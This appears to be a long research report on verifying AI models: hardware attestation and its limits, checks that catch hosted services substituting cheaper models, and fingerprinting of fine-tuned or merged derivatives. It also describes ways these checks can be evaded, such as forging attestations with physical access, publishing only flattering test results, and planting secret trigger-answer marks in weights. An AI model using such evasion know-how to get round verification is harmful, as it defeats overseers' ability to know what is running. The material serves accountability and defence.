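Every check in the exchange leads back to a certificate from Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or Amazon. If the maker certified a key for a fake processor, or lost control of its root key, a verifier could not detect it. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the makers.

Outsiders also know little about the NVIDIA system they are trusting. Only a driver in the GPU system has public source code, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together the rest from experiments, patents and conference talks, and in places they could only speculate. They couldn't determine which of two small processors on the chip produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents name one and a talk names the other. They think the difference doesn't affect security, but it shows the limits of independent examination.

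Even an honest chipmaker can make mistakes that weaken a TEE. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a firmware flaw in some recent processors that could let a machine's administrator compromise the integrity of what was running inside the TEE.

When a flaw is found, the maker issues an update and stops vouching for the old version, and verifiers reject machines that still run it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists what the affected machines need for each disclosed flaw. Imamura points out that old evidence must be rejected too, so a test result attested on a machine with the flawed version no longer passes, and someone has to rerun the test on an updated machine. This could complicate an investigation that depends on an attestation from last year, even if it was valid at the time.

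Dishonest TEE makers are harder to deal with. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that users can choose which makers to trust. This makes forgery harder, but it also puts the secret weights and test questions into more TEEs, and a failure in any one of them could leak both. A developer worried about theft may well prefer to trust a single maker.

### Secret weights and certified properties

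In the worked example, the customer could hash the weights because they were public. The weights of the best-known commercial models are secret, so a customer who received an attested hash for one would have nothing to compare it with. Imamura writes that such a verifier can only confirm that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". He traces the point to Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble, who argued in 2004 that a program's hash identifies it without guaranteeing anything about it.

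Even a meaningless hash can help a customer detect changes to a model, though it reveals nothing about what the model is like. If a vendor promised not to change the model but the hash is different on Tuesday from what it was on Monday, the customer has reason to ask why.

Imamura proposes certifying a property of the secret file. A public testing program running inside a TEE hashes the secret weights, tests them, and attests to the hash and the result together. Later, a server running the model attests to the hash of the weights it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the verifier knows that the running model is the one that got that result, without seeing the weights. For ordinary software, Imamura adds another TEE, which turns secret source code into a program and attests to the hashes of both. Weights don't need this step because the test applies to them directly.

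The testing program has to be public. Otherwise the verifier would still have to trust the developer's word about the test, if not about the model.

Imamura's prototype checks a short Python program for errors and security problems inside an older kind of Intel TEE, and produces an attestation of the result. It doesn't test a model, and Imamura reports no timings or costs. Schnabl and colleagues provide better evidence that the idea works for language models. They had already run benchmarks on a real model, and their design ties the results to the weights in the same way.

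Under both designs, a developer can run many tests and publish only the flattering results, and each attestation will still be genuine. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to specify in advance which tests they require. The usefulness of a certified score also depends on the benchmark. A 51.4 per cent score on a general knowledge test would distinguish one model from another only roughly, and it provides very little evidence of whether the model would break into someone's network.

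### Software that loads correctly and behaves badly

A valid attestation is compatible with almost any behaviour. Duddu and He give a clear example in a study of privacy. They ran three models inside a TEE, gave each one documents containing private details, and asked questions worded to extract those details. Two of the models revealed private text every time, and the third did so 57 per cent of the time. The TEE worked properly throughout and protected the documents from the machine's owner, but the models' answers still exposed them.

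After Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added the second model to check the answers, the rate fell to about 1 per cent for all three. This improvement came from changes to the model and the system around it, and attestation lets an outsider confirm that the improved version, including the checking model, is the one running.

The software can also change after the TEE has measured it. Imamura gives the example of a shared library, code that several programs use, which someone could replace without altering the program that depends on it. A Linux feature can address this by hashing files as the system uses them and recording the hashes in a log that the attestation covers. The verifier then has many more hashes to check and needs a policy for which combinations to accept.

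An investigator usually wants to know what a model did on one occasion. An attested reply is the most useful kind of evidence for this because it records that specific weights, given specific instructions and input, produced a specific text. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use for self-driving cars, where an operator could show in court after an accident that the model driving the car was the one that had passed the audit.

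Ansari found no vendor that attests to each reply, and he puts this among the capabilities he expects to take five to ten years, because important components are missing. Duddu and He published a working version the same month, for models with 7 to 9 billion weights and with almost no overhead, so Ansari's estimate looks too long. The remaining obstacles are scale and vendors' willingness, as they are for attested inference in general.

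Attestation of a model's reply covers only the text. An agent's harmful act usually happens when other software, often on the operator's own computer, takes that text and sends an email or runs a command. Unless that software also runs in a TEE, the operator could alter or replace the text first.

### Whose machine it is, and where

An attestation identifies a genuine processor and its software, but it doesn't normally show who owns the machine or which building or country it is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes three things that people often confuse: keeping the owner out of the TEE, proving which software is inside, and proving who has physical control of the machine. Chip makers provide the first two.

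Some cloud companies add the third by signing a statement that a machine is theirs, and the post compares them.

| Provider | Does it sign for the machine? | What outsiders can check about the software |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro Enclaves) | Yes, one Amazon signature covers everything | The hash of the customer's software, on Amazon's word, since no separate chip maker is involved |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through its own certificates | The processor measures a layer of Microsoft software, which in turn reports on the customer's |
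| Google Cloud (standard virtual machines with TDX or SEV-SNP) | No | The processor's own report, including Google's firmware, which Google publishes without the source code |
| OVH and OpenMetal | No | The processor's own report, with no cloud company's software in between |

Every option in the table has a weakness. Amazon's attestation is the simplest to check, but Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's own software for isolation and lack the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's TEEs, so some people don't count them as TEEs. With Google's standard service, a verifier can't tell from the attestation whether a machine is in a Google data centre or in a private basement with the same firmware. Google signs for machines in a more restricted service called Confidential Space, and the post mentions reports that Google was working on something similar for the standard service.

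Two projects would extend this to other companies. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets whoever runs a machine sign a statement that they control that particular processor. Resetting the processor to its factory state changes its identifier, so the old statement no longer applies. When the post appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools to use it. The other project, Proof of Cloud, is for cases where the hosting company can't or won't sign such a statement. People go and confirm that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. This is slow because each processor needs its own check. The project's public register was not yet open to searches.

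Both would identify only the company hosting the machine, not the customer who decides what it does.

### Physical possession and vetted sites

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that someone with physical possession of a server could forge its attestations with equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. This made it much more important to know who holds the machine. The attack works on recent Intel and AMD server processors, and it also affects the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the CPU's TEE.

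The chip makers replied that they had never promised to prevent this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the research, says that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason. In December 2025, however, AMD released updates for a different problem that also requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes those updates but repeats that such problems are outside what AMD commits to protect against.

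The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from Amazon and worries mainly about hackers. It is much less reassuring for attribution, because the operator whose account is in doubt may have physical possession of the server. An attestation from a machine in that operator's own building is now weak evidence if the operator had a reason to forge it and a modest budget.

Imamura therefore proposes that the machines that test and certify models should belong to a third party with no reason to cheat for either the developer or the auditor. He thinks cloud companies are the natural choice because they guard their data centres closely and often keep the locations secret. Blockchain networks that used to admit any machine with a valid attestation also no longer rely on attestation alone. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every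 network that published a response to the 2025 findings either already had some other control on who could join or added one. Secret Network, for example, admits machines in Microsoft's cloud without manual approval, while others need a place on an approved list or a vote.

A reader commenting on the post objected that this amounts to giving up on TEEs and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon instead. The author replied that the data centre provides the physical protection the processor lacks, by keeping the machine out of an attacker's hands. Both are partly right. A vetted site does little for anyone who mainly fears the cloud company, or a government that can compel it. But a cloud company with no stake in the answer can be trusted fairly well to confirm which weights a customer was running, and the attestation still prevents the customer from lying about it.

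Remote attestation works less well when the AI vendor is also the cloud company. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, so anyone relying on an attestation from there would have to trust Google with both the model and the data centre.

### Machines that never answer

All of this depends on the machine replying when a verifier sends it a random number. Someone running an open-weight model on a gaming computer, or a stolen model on a private server, can ignore the request, and many of their machines couldn't produce a suitable attestation anyway. For this reason, Ansari restricts his readiness ratings to commercial providers and treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in coverage. He also concludes that none of his twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

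A missing attestation, like a missing signature, is little reason for suspicion, because hardly any commercial services currently offer attested inference. Attestation also can't show how many copies of a model exist. A hundred machines could each attest to the same weight hash while another machine ran the same weights and never responded to an attestation request.

People can give operators a reason to provide attestation by making something valuable depend on it. The blockchain networks do this by admitting only machines with a valid attestation, and a regulator might one day do it by making attestation a condition of selling access to a model. This doesn't work on an operator who wants neither to join the network nor to sell access, so an investigator has to rely on whatever the model left behind, usually its outputs.

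## Checking from its outputs which model a service runs

Hardly any hosted services offer attestation, so their customers are exposed to model substitution, in which a service names one model but runs another, or runs a cheaper version of the one it named. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives two main motives. A service can save money by replacing a large model such as Llama-3.1-405B with Llama-3.1-70B, or by compressing the weights. A busy service may also divert requests to a variant with spare capacity. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substituting the model for all of a customer's requests from doing so for only some of them, which is harder to notice because most of the replies still come from the named model.

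### An audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini through the seller's own accounts, without disclosing where the requests go. These services, which they call shadow APIs, are popular where the official services are expensive or unavailable. The researchers found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They tested three, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range of models, and requested the same eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

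Their main test, LLMmap, sends prompts to an endpoint and finds the model in a reference collection whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) best matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance. The endpoints advertised as GPT-5 by two of the sellers best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and the third seller's GPT-4o-mini endpoint best matched Qwen2.5-7B.

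Zhang and colleagues measured how often the test makes mistakes by setting up six endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest cases and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average, so testing error is unlikely to explain eleven flags.

Four of the eleven, though, matched a model from the same maker that was larger or newer than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller is unlikely to do that to save money. The test may confuse closely related models more often than the six-endpoint trial suggests, or the sellers may be careless about where they send requests.

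The test also seems to have missed a problem with Gemini-2.5-flash, which matched its advertised name at all three sellers but answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. They point out that a mismatch doesn't show that a seller meant to deceive anyone, and they don't extend their results to the other 14 services.

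### What each kind of check requires

Researchers have developed four main kinds of check, which differ in how much help they need from the provider.

| Check | What the verifier must hold | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison of many outputs | The named model's weights, or a large sample of its genuine outputs | Its ordinary replies |
| Replay of internal activations | The weights, hardware to run them, and the full prompt and reply | A compact record of the model's internal values |
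| Replay with a shared random seed | The same, plus the exact procedure for choosing tokens | The seed used for each reply |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | A trusted commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash | A mathematical proof for each reply |

### Comparing many outputs

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software then draws one at random. Providers can adjust the draw, for example by raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Many also add their own standing instructions, usually without documenting any of this. Honest services running the same weights therefore produce noticeably different text, and a statistical test has to allow for these differences.

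*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a service runs the model it names. The verifier sends 200 prompts and runs each reply through their own copy of the named model to measure the reply's surprisal, or how unlikely the model was to produce it. They then find the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the differences that affect every reply, and count the replies whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations above what is expected. The service fails if there are too many (more than 7 out of 200 in one set-up). Mei and colleagues set this limit by simulating honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations.

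The researchers tested the method on 26 honest commercial endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-positive rate at any endpoint was 6.9 per cent. To simulate cheating, they mixed real replies from other models into replies from their own copy. With 10 per cent of the replies replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

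Two earlier statistical tests, including one that Zhang and colleagues used as a second check, detected nothing in the same comparison once they had to allow for the same honest variation. Mei and colleagues adapted and ran these competing tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the result is a reason to be careful with older audits.

The new test is weakest at detecting substitutes closely related to the expected model. On long replies, it detected the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, running on its developer's own platform, at most 7 per cent of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from that model. Services that had compressed the weights to 4 bits also passed the test when it used short replies.

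One service openly adds its own standing instructions to Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged the service in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. A failed test is therefore evidence that the text differs from what the verifier expected, but different weights are only one possible reason.

Outsiders can't use this test on GPT-5 or Claude because they don't have the weights. They can instead buy reference outputs from the official service, as Zhang and colleagues did, but then they have to trust that the service runs the model it advertises.

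### Replaying the model's internal values

Verifiers need far less text if the provider also records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest activations from the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through their own copy of the model and compares its activations with the record.

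The two sets rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different GPUs add them in different orders, so the same weights give slightly different results. Rounding affects small values most, so TOPLOC keeps only the largest.

In tests with three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size between honest runs on different GPUs and software. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every reply changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38, which accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one. They chose the limit after examining some of the same results, so the perfect score probably overstates the test's accuracy a little, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide.

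Checking an output is much quicker than generating it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in real use, for a model whose training relied on untrusted contributors' computers. Checking ran up to 100 times faster than generation. The organisers could also check only a random sample of outputs, because contributors didn't know which ones would be checked and lost money if one failed.

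Small changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation only by a narrow margin, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be difficult to detect too. A more basic limit is that the record shows only that the named model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which applies inference checks to the theft of weights, therefore describes such records as evidence that an output can be reconstructed, which is weaker than evidence of how it was generated.

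### Replaying the random choices

A verifier can also check the remaining step, the random draw. Computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed and the model's probabilities can therefore work out the next token with almost no uncertainty.

One common way to draw a token is to lay the tokens' probabilities end to end as intervals between 0 and 1, use the seed to generate a number in that range, and pick the token whose interval contains the number. In the invented example below, a model writes three tokens, choosing from only A, B and C each time. The last two columns are for a compressed version of the same model.

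| Position | Number from the seed | Named model's probabilities (A, B, C) | Its token | Compressed model's probabilities (A, B, C) | Its token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | B | 0.54, 0.28, 0.18 | B |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | A | 0.66, 0.22, 0.12 | A |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | B | 0.50, 0.36, 0.14 | A |

At the first position, A covers the range from 0 to 0.50 and B covers 0.50 to 0.80, so the number from the seed, 0.62, gives B. If a provider claims to run the named model but returns B, A, A, the third token is one that the named model would not have chosen with this seed. Rounding could cause the same mismatch, but only when the number from the seed falls very close to a boundary. Both versions choose the same first two tokens, so those tokens don't help tell them apart, and a verifier needs a fairly long text to find enough differences.

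Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this idea into a test called Token-DiFR. They mainly used a different sampling method, which adds noise from the seed to each token's score and picks the highest. The test measures how far the provider's token scores below the verifier's choice, which is zero when they match, and averages this over many tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, honest copies on different hardware matched the verifier's choice on 99 per cent of tokens, while a copy compressed to 4 bits still matched on 92 per cent.

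Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of text from the compressed model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen batch from the uncompressed model. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag many honest providers, so an AUC this high does not mean that the test wrongly accuses fewer than one provider in a thousand. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, the AUC at 300 tokens was 0.9993. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only cut-offs with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, the score was 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens, still only a page or two of text, to reach 1.000. But even with 10,000 tokens, the standard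 version of the test couldn't reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on this model.

The same researchers also developed Activation-DiFR, which compares activations as TOPLOC does but condenses them differently and needs 25 to 75 per cent less data for the same accuracy. It detected 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B almost perfectly from four tokens. It works without the sampling seed but doesn't check whether tokens were sampled correctly.

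Few customers could use Token-DiFR on ordinary traffic today, because the provider has to let them set the seed and disclose exactly how it draws tokens. A simpler version for open-weight models sets the temperature to zero, so the software always takes the most probable token and there is no random draw to reproduce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this version to check five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's results were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised.

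Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older standing instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. A customer who had seen only the scores might have accused both companies of substituting another model. A good score also applies only to requests at temperature zero, and a dishonest provider could handle those more faithfully than other requests.

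Vendors may be best placed to use these checks, because they have the weights and the seeds and a strong reason to catch their own mistakes. The checks could find problems like the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Proving the computation

Unlike the replay methods, a cryptographic proof doesn't require the verifier to have the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which it can't later change without detection, and attaches to each reply a proof that the committed weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights. Of the four methods, only this one could, in principle, give a customer strong evidence about a secret model without the reliance on a chip maker that remote attestation requires. But as with an attested hash, the customer still wouldn't learn what the model is like.

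The obstacle is that the provider has to do computationally heavy cryptography for every small step of the calculation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, measured zkLLM, a leading proof system for language models, on Llama-2-7B with a consumer GPU. Proving one inference took 388.3 seconds, and checking the 183 kB proof took 2.36 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite a proving time of 803 seconds for the 13-billion-weight version. They also repeat an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token reply, which assumes a separate proof for every token.

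Published figures for zkLLM sometimes conflict. Ong and colleagues give the same 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Anchuri and colleagues measured 2.36 seconds on the smaller model, which suggests that the 803-second figure is mislabelled. Either way, the system is too slow for a chatbot.

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed a much faster protocol that checks only a random part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the activations from a run by hashing them and combining the hashes, much as Sharif does with training documents. After that, the verifier chooses a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, with one neuron in each layer. The provider reveals the activations and weights needed to recalculate each neuron on the path, and the verifier checks that the results agree.

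On Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, about 1/67,000 of zkLLM's proving time, and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof is roughly 3.4 MB, about 19 times the size of zkLLM's.

This faster method is less certain than zkLLM, which proves every step, because a random path can easily miss a small change. If a provider altered a single neuron in a layer of 4,096 (the size of Llama-2-7B's hidden layers), one path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. Running a different model is much easier to detect because it changes values throughout the network. In a test with only 25 short texts, checking random paths consistently distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version. Protection against a provider that may alter the calculation in any way remains an open problem for language models.

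The protocol also reveals some of the weights and activations to the verifier, so it lacks the main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs for secret models. It looks best suited to open-weight models and to providers that face many checks and a serious penalty for failing one. A provider that routinely substitutes models would probably be caught soon, even if each check had a modest chance of detecting the substitution.

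### From a matching model to a running copy

Three of the four checks need something extra from the provider, and a provider that substitutes models has little reason to supply it. The organisers of INTELLECT-2 solved this problem by paying only for work that passed, but ordinary customers rarely have the leverage to do the same.

Even with full cooperation, these methods only test whether a known service runs a named model, and an investigator usually needs to know more than that. They can't find an instance that nobody has located, because there is nothing to send prompts to. A replay also requires the full text the model was given, including its standing instructions, which the victim of an agent rarely has.

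Some of the checks can't identify which model wrote a particular reply. Mei and colleagues' test evaluates a batch of 200 replies together, so it might show that a service had used a different model for a tenth of its replies without identifying which ones. The activation and seed methods can work on a single reply if it is long enough, but every instance running the same weights with the same input and settings would match.

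None of the checks identifies the operator, and the resellers in Zhang and colleagues' audit make the operator harder to identify. They use their own accounts with the official vendors, so when a request does reach the advertised model, the vendor's records show the reseller's account and not the customer who sent the request. Of the 17 resellers, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly disclose who they were.

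## Tracing fine-tuned, merged and distilled models to their source

The checks on hosted services test whether a service is running a particular named model. They help much less when someone has altered a model and released it under a new name. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, compression or merging (combining the weights of several models into one). All of these change the hash, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama fails to match Llama's hash, just as an unrelated model would.

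An investigator could look up a model's ancestry if every maker had signed a record of the model it started from, but even the unsigned records have large gaps. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face and found that more than half of the entries for a model's licence and for how it was derived from its parent were blank. They trained software to guess the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of chains of descent they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. However, the uploader supplies the configuration file and tags and can edit them.

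A model fingerprint is a trait of a model's weights or behaviour that usually survives alteration and that unrelated models rarely share. An investigator measures it in the suspected derivative and the possible source, then checks whether the results are similar enough to pass a cut-off. Unlike a hash comparison, which requires an exact match, this test is statistical and can miss a real derivative or flag an unrelated model. Raising the similarity cut-off reduces false flags but misses more derivatives.

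### Planted marks and measured traits

Some fingerprints are marks, often called watermarks, that the owner plants before release. A common method is to train the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give that answer, so getting it is strong evidence that a model derives from the owner's. One such scheme, Chain & Hash, links its questions cryptographically so that nobody else can credibly claim to have planted them. Other methods alter the weights directly, in a pattern the owner can recognise.

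The owner has to plant the mark before releasing the model, though, and planting it can make the model slightly worse, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. Planted marks also get lost. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) looked for two kinds of planted mark in 48 derivatives of six base models. One kind worked 52.1 per cent of the time and the other 58.3 per cent.

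The alternative is to measure a trait the model already has, which needs no preparation. In the same comparison, three methods of this type identified the right base model every time. The comparison favors these methods because they only had to pick the closest of six model families, while a planted mark required the model to give a secret answer. They also needed the suspect model's weights, which the maker of a hosted model can withhold, while the planted marks needed only the model's replies.

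### Refusal vectors

Xu and Sheng's own method, one of the three that need the weights, fingerprints a model by how it reacts to requests it should refuse. The investigator runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records its activations at each layer. For each layer, the investigator subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average to get a direction, called the refusal vector, then averages these vectors over most of the layers to get the fingerprint. Fingerprints that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0.

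Eight independently trained models scored between −0.02 and 0.03 against each other. Derivatives of seven base models scored far higher against their own base: 0.97 to 0.99 for compressed versions, 0.68 to 0.93 for fine-tuned ones, and 0.67 to 0.79 for merged ones. (Xu and Sheng also write that ordinary derivatives exceed 0.80, but their merged models all scored below that.) In a larger test, the method picked the right family for all 76 derivatives of six base models.

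Related models score much higher than unrelated ones, which is the best reason to trust this method. Xu and Sheng suggest a cut-off of 0.2. Two models whose makers had removed the refusal training still scored about 0.5. Pruning, which deletes part of the weights, had a larger effect, and a pruned Llama scored about 0.3 against other Llama derivatives. With a shortened fingerprint meant for quick comparison, the same model scored 0.08 to 0.16, which is below the cut-off and overlaps with the scores of unrelated models.

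Eight unrelated models are also a small sample for estimating a false-positive rate. Xu and Sheng see the method mainly as a tool for regulators or platforms that can require temporary access to a model's weights.

### LLMPrint and Stemma

Two other methods require the original model but only the outputs of the suspect model. For LLMPrint, Hu and colleagues use a search program to generate roughly 300 prompts. Each prompt gives the original model a slight preference for one of two chosen words as the first word of its reply. A derivative usually inherits these preferences, while an unrelated model would match them only by chance. The investigator counts how many preferences the suspect shares and compares the count with a cut-off set using models known to be unrelated.

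If the service reveals word probabilities, as some do, each prompt needs only one query. Otherwise the investigator has to send each prompt about 100 times and count the words that come back, which makes 30,000 queries per suspect. Preparing the prompts for an 8-billion-weight model took about 60 hours on one GPU, but the owner has to do this only once.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use shared mistakes to test whether a suspect model derives from an original. They give the original 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test and select 40 that it consistently answers with the same wrong option, even when the options are reordered. They leave out mistakes that an unrelated model usually makes too. The suspect answers each question four times with the options rearranged, and its score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the original's mistake.

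In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as the original model on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separately trained model from the same developer, did so on 10. With 40 random questions, the numbers were 32 and 21, so much of the gap between the two models comes from how the questions were selected.

| Method | What the investigator sees of the suspect | Models tested | Derivatives detected | Innocent models flagged |
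|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | Probabilities of words | 463 fine-tuned and 230 compressed versions of five base models | 87.5% to 96.7%, depending on the base and the alteration | 0% to 0.6% |
| LLMPrint | Text only | The same | 81.2% to 98.4% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Stemma | Text only | 770 pairs from 56 models, including merged and distilled ones | 87.8% | 1%, set by choice of cut-off |

The false-positive rates in the table are less certain than they look. For each base model, the unrelated models that Hu and colleagues tested were all derivatives of the other four. A fingerprint that distinguishes Llama from Mistral will probably also distinguish Llama from most of Mistral's derivatives, so testing hundreds of these models provides less evidence than testing hundreds of independent ones. Even with 463 independent models, a test that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of unrelated models would have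 about a one in ten chance of flagging none of them.

Stemma's comparison includes harder cases, because three of its seven groups descend from different Qwen models. But it has only 672 innocent pairs, so a 1 per cent false-positive rate amounts to six or seven pairs. The cut-off that gives this rate also comes from those same pairs.

The two studies also disagree sharply about LLMPrint. Hu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 for the text-only version, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMPrint on their own collection of models, its AUC was 0.516, compared with 0.967 for Stemma. They attribute the low score to the formatting that chat software adds to a user's message, which the investigator may not have used when preparing the prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLMPrint reached only 0.615 when both models used chat formatting.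 When neither model used it, another competing method scored slightly higher than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965).

Each team ran its competitors' methods itself and found its own to be the best, so an independent evaluation would be more reliable than either set of figures. For hosted models, the evidence for Stemma is stronger because it also worked when the researchers changed the standing instructions, temperature and other settings. It still detected 93.5 per cent of related pairs, again wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

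LLMPrint mostly missed derivatives that had become much worse than their parent. The missed versions of Mistral-7B, for example, had lost around 20 per cent on standard tests of ability. Hu and colleagues see this as a weakness of those models and not of the fingerprint. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect a valuable product, but the misses matter more to someone investigating harm, because a poor copy can still cause it. All of these rates are for ordinary alterations, and someone trying to hide a model's origin can make any of the methods less reliable.

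### Similarity without descent

Even an accurate measurement of similarity can mislead, because models can be similar for reasons other than descent. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model rated most likely to come next. They read these ratings from a layer near the end of the model, which requires access to the weights, but a version that uses the final output works slightly better.

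The similarity of two lists is the number of tokens on both divided by the number on at least one. If two models share 13 of their 20 tokens, their lists contain 27 distinct tokens in total, and the score is 13/27, or 0.48. TokenPrint averages this score over all 250 sentences. Some of the overlap comes from two models having similar vocabularies, so Wu and colleagues also give a corrected score, which subtracts the overlap between answers to different sentences.

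| Relationship | Pairs | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on the same data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| A fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| A developer's older model and its successor | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models in the first row are from Pythia, a family of models of several sizes trained on the same text for research. They share no weights, yet on average they are more alike than the fine-tuned models and their bases. An investigator who used 0.39 as the threshold for identifying derivatives would, on average, have flagged all three pairs.

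The table shows that a score of about 0.4 is not proof of descent. It doesn't show that shared data generally makes models more alike than shared weights do, because the top two rows contain only three pairs each and their corrected scores are nearly equal. Wu and colleagues found the same effect outside Pythia. OpenAI's GPT-2-XL and Meta's OPT-6.7B scored 0.40, which they attribute to related training data. Models other organisations trained on Pythia's dataset also scored well above unrelated ones, including one with a completely different architecture.

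The average for fine-tuned models covers three pairs, which scored 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. The lowest score is not far above the average for unrelated models. All three fine-tuned models had been heavily retrained. Lighter retraining leaves far more of the fingerprint in place. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 0.81 against its chat version.

That 0.81 was the highest score between any two different models in the main collection, and compression can bring a model's score against its own original almost that low. One model stored in 8 bits scored 0.92 against its uncompressed version, but two models stored in 4 bits scored 0.85 and 0.82. The 0.82 was for the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B, so TokenPrint can hardly distinguish a heavily compressed copy of that model from its base model. This wouldn't lead to an accusation against an unrelated developer, but it would be a problem if an investigator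 needed to know which of the two models someone had copied.

TokenPrint is more useful for narrowing a search. Wu and colleagues took five models with known bases and ranked 33 candidates for each. The true base came first for one model and second for the other four, behind a close relative such as the chat version of the same base. When they removed the true base from the list, a model from the same developer still came first each time. Some candidate always ranks first, so first place alone is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues don't set a cut-off or give a false-positive rate for individual accusations, and they advise against using a score as "standalone proof of a specific training history".

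### Two million models and fifty possible parents

A test with a small false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations if an investigator runs it on enough models. Ajibode and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at over two million. A test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them. It would still wrongly flag about 3,170 if the investigator ran it only on the 317,133 language models in their study.

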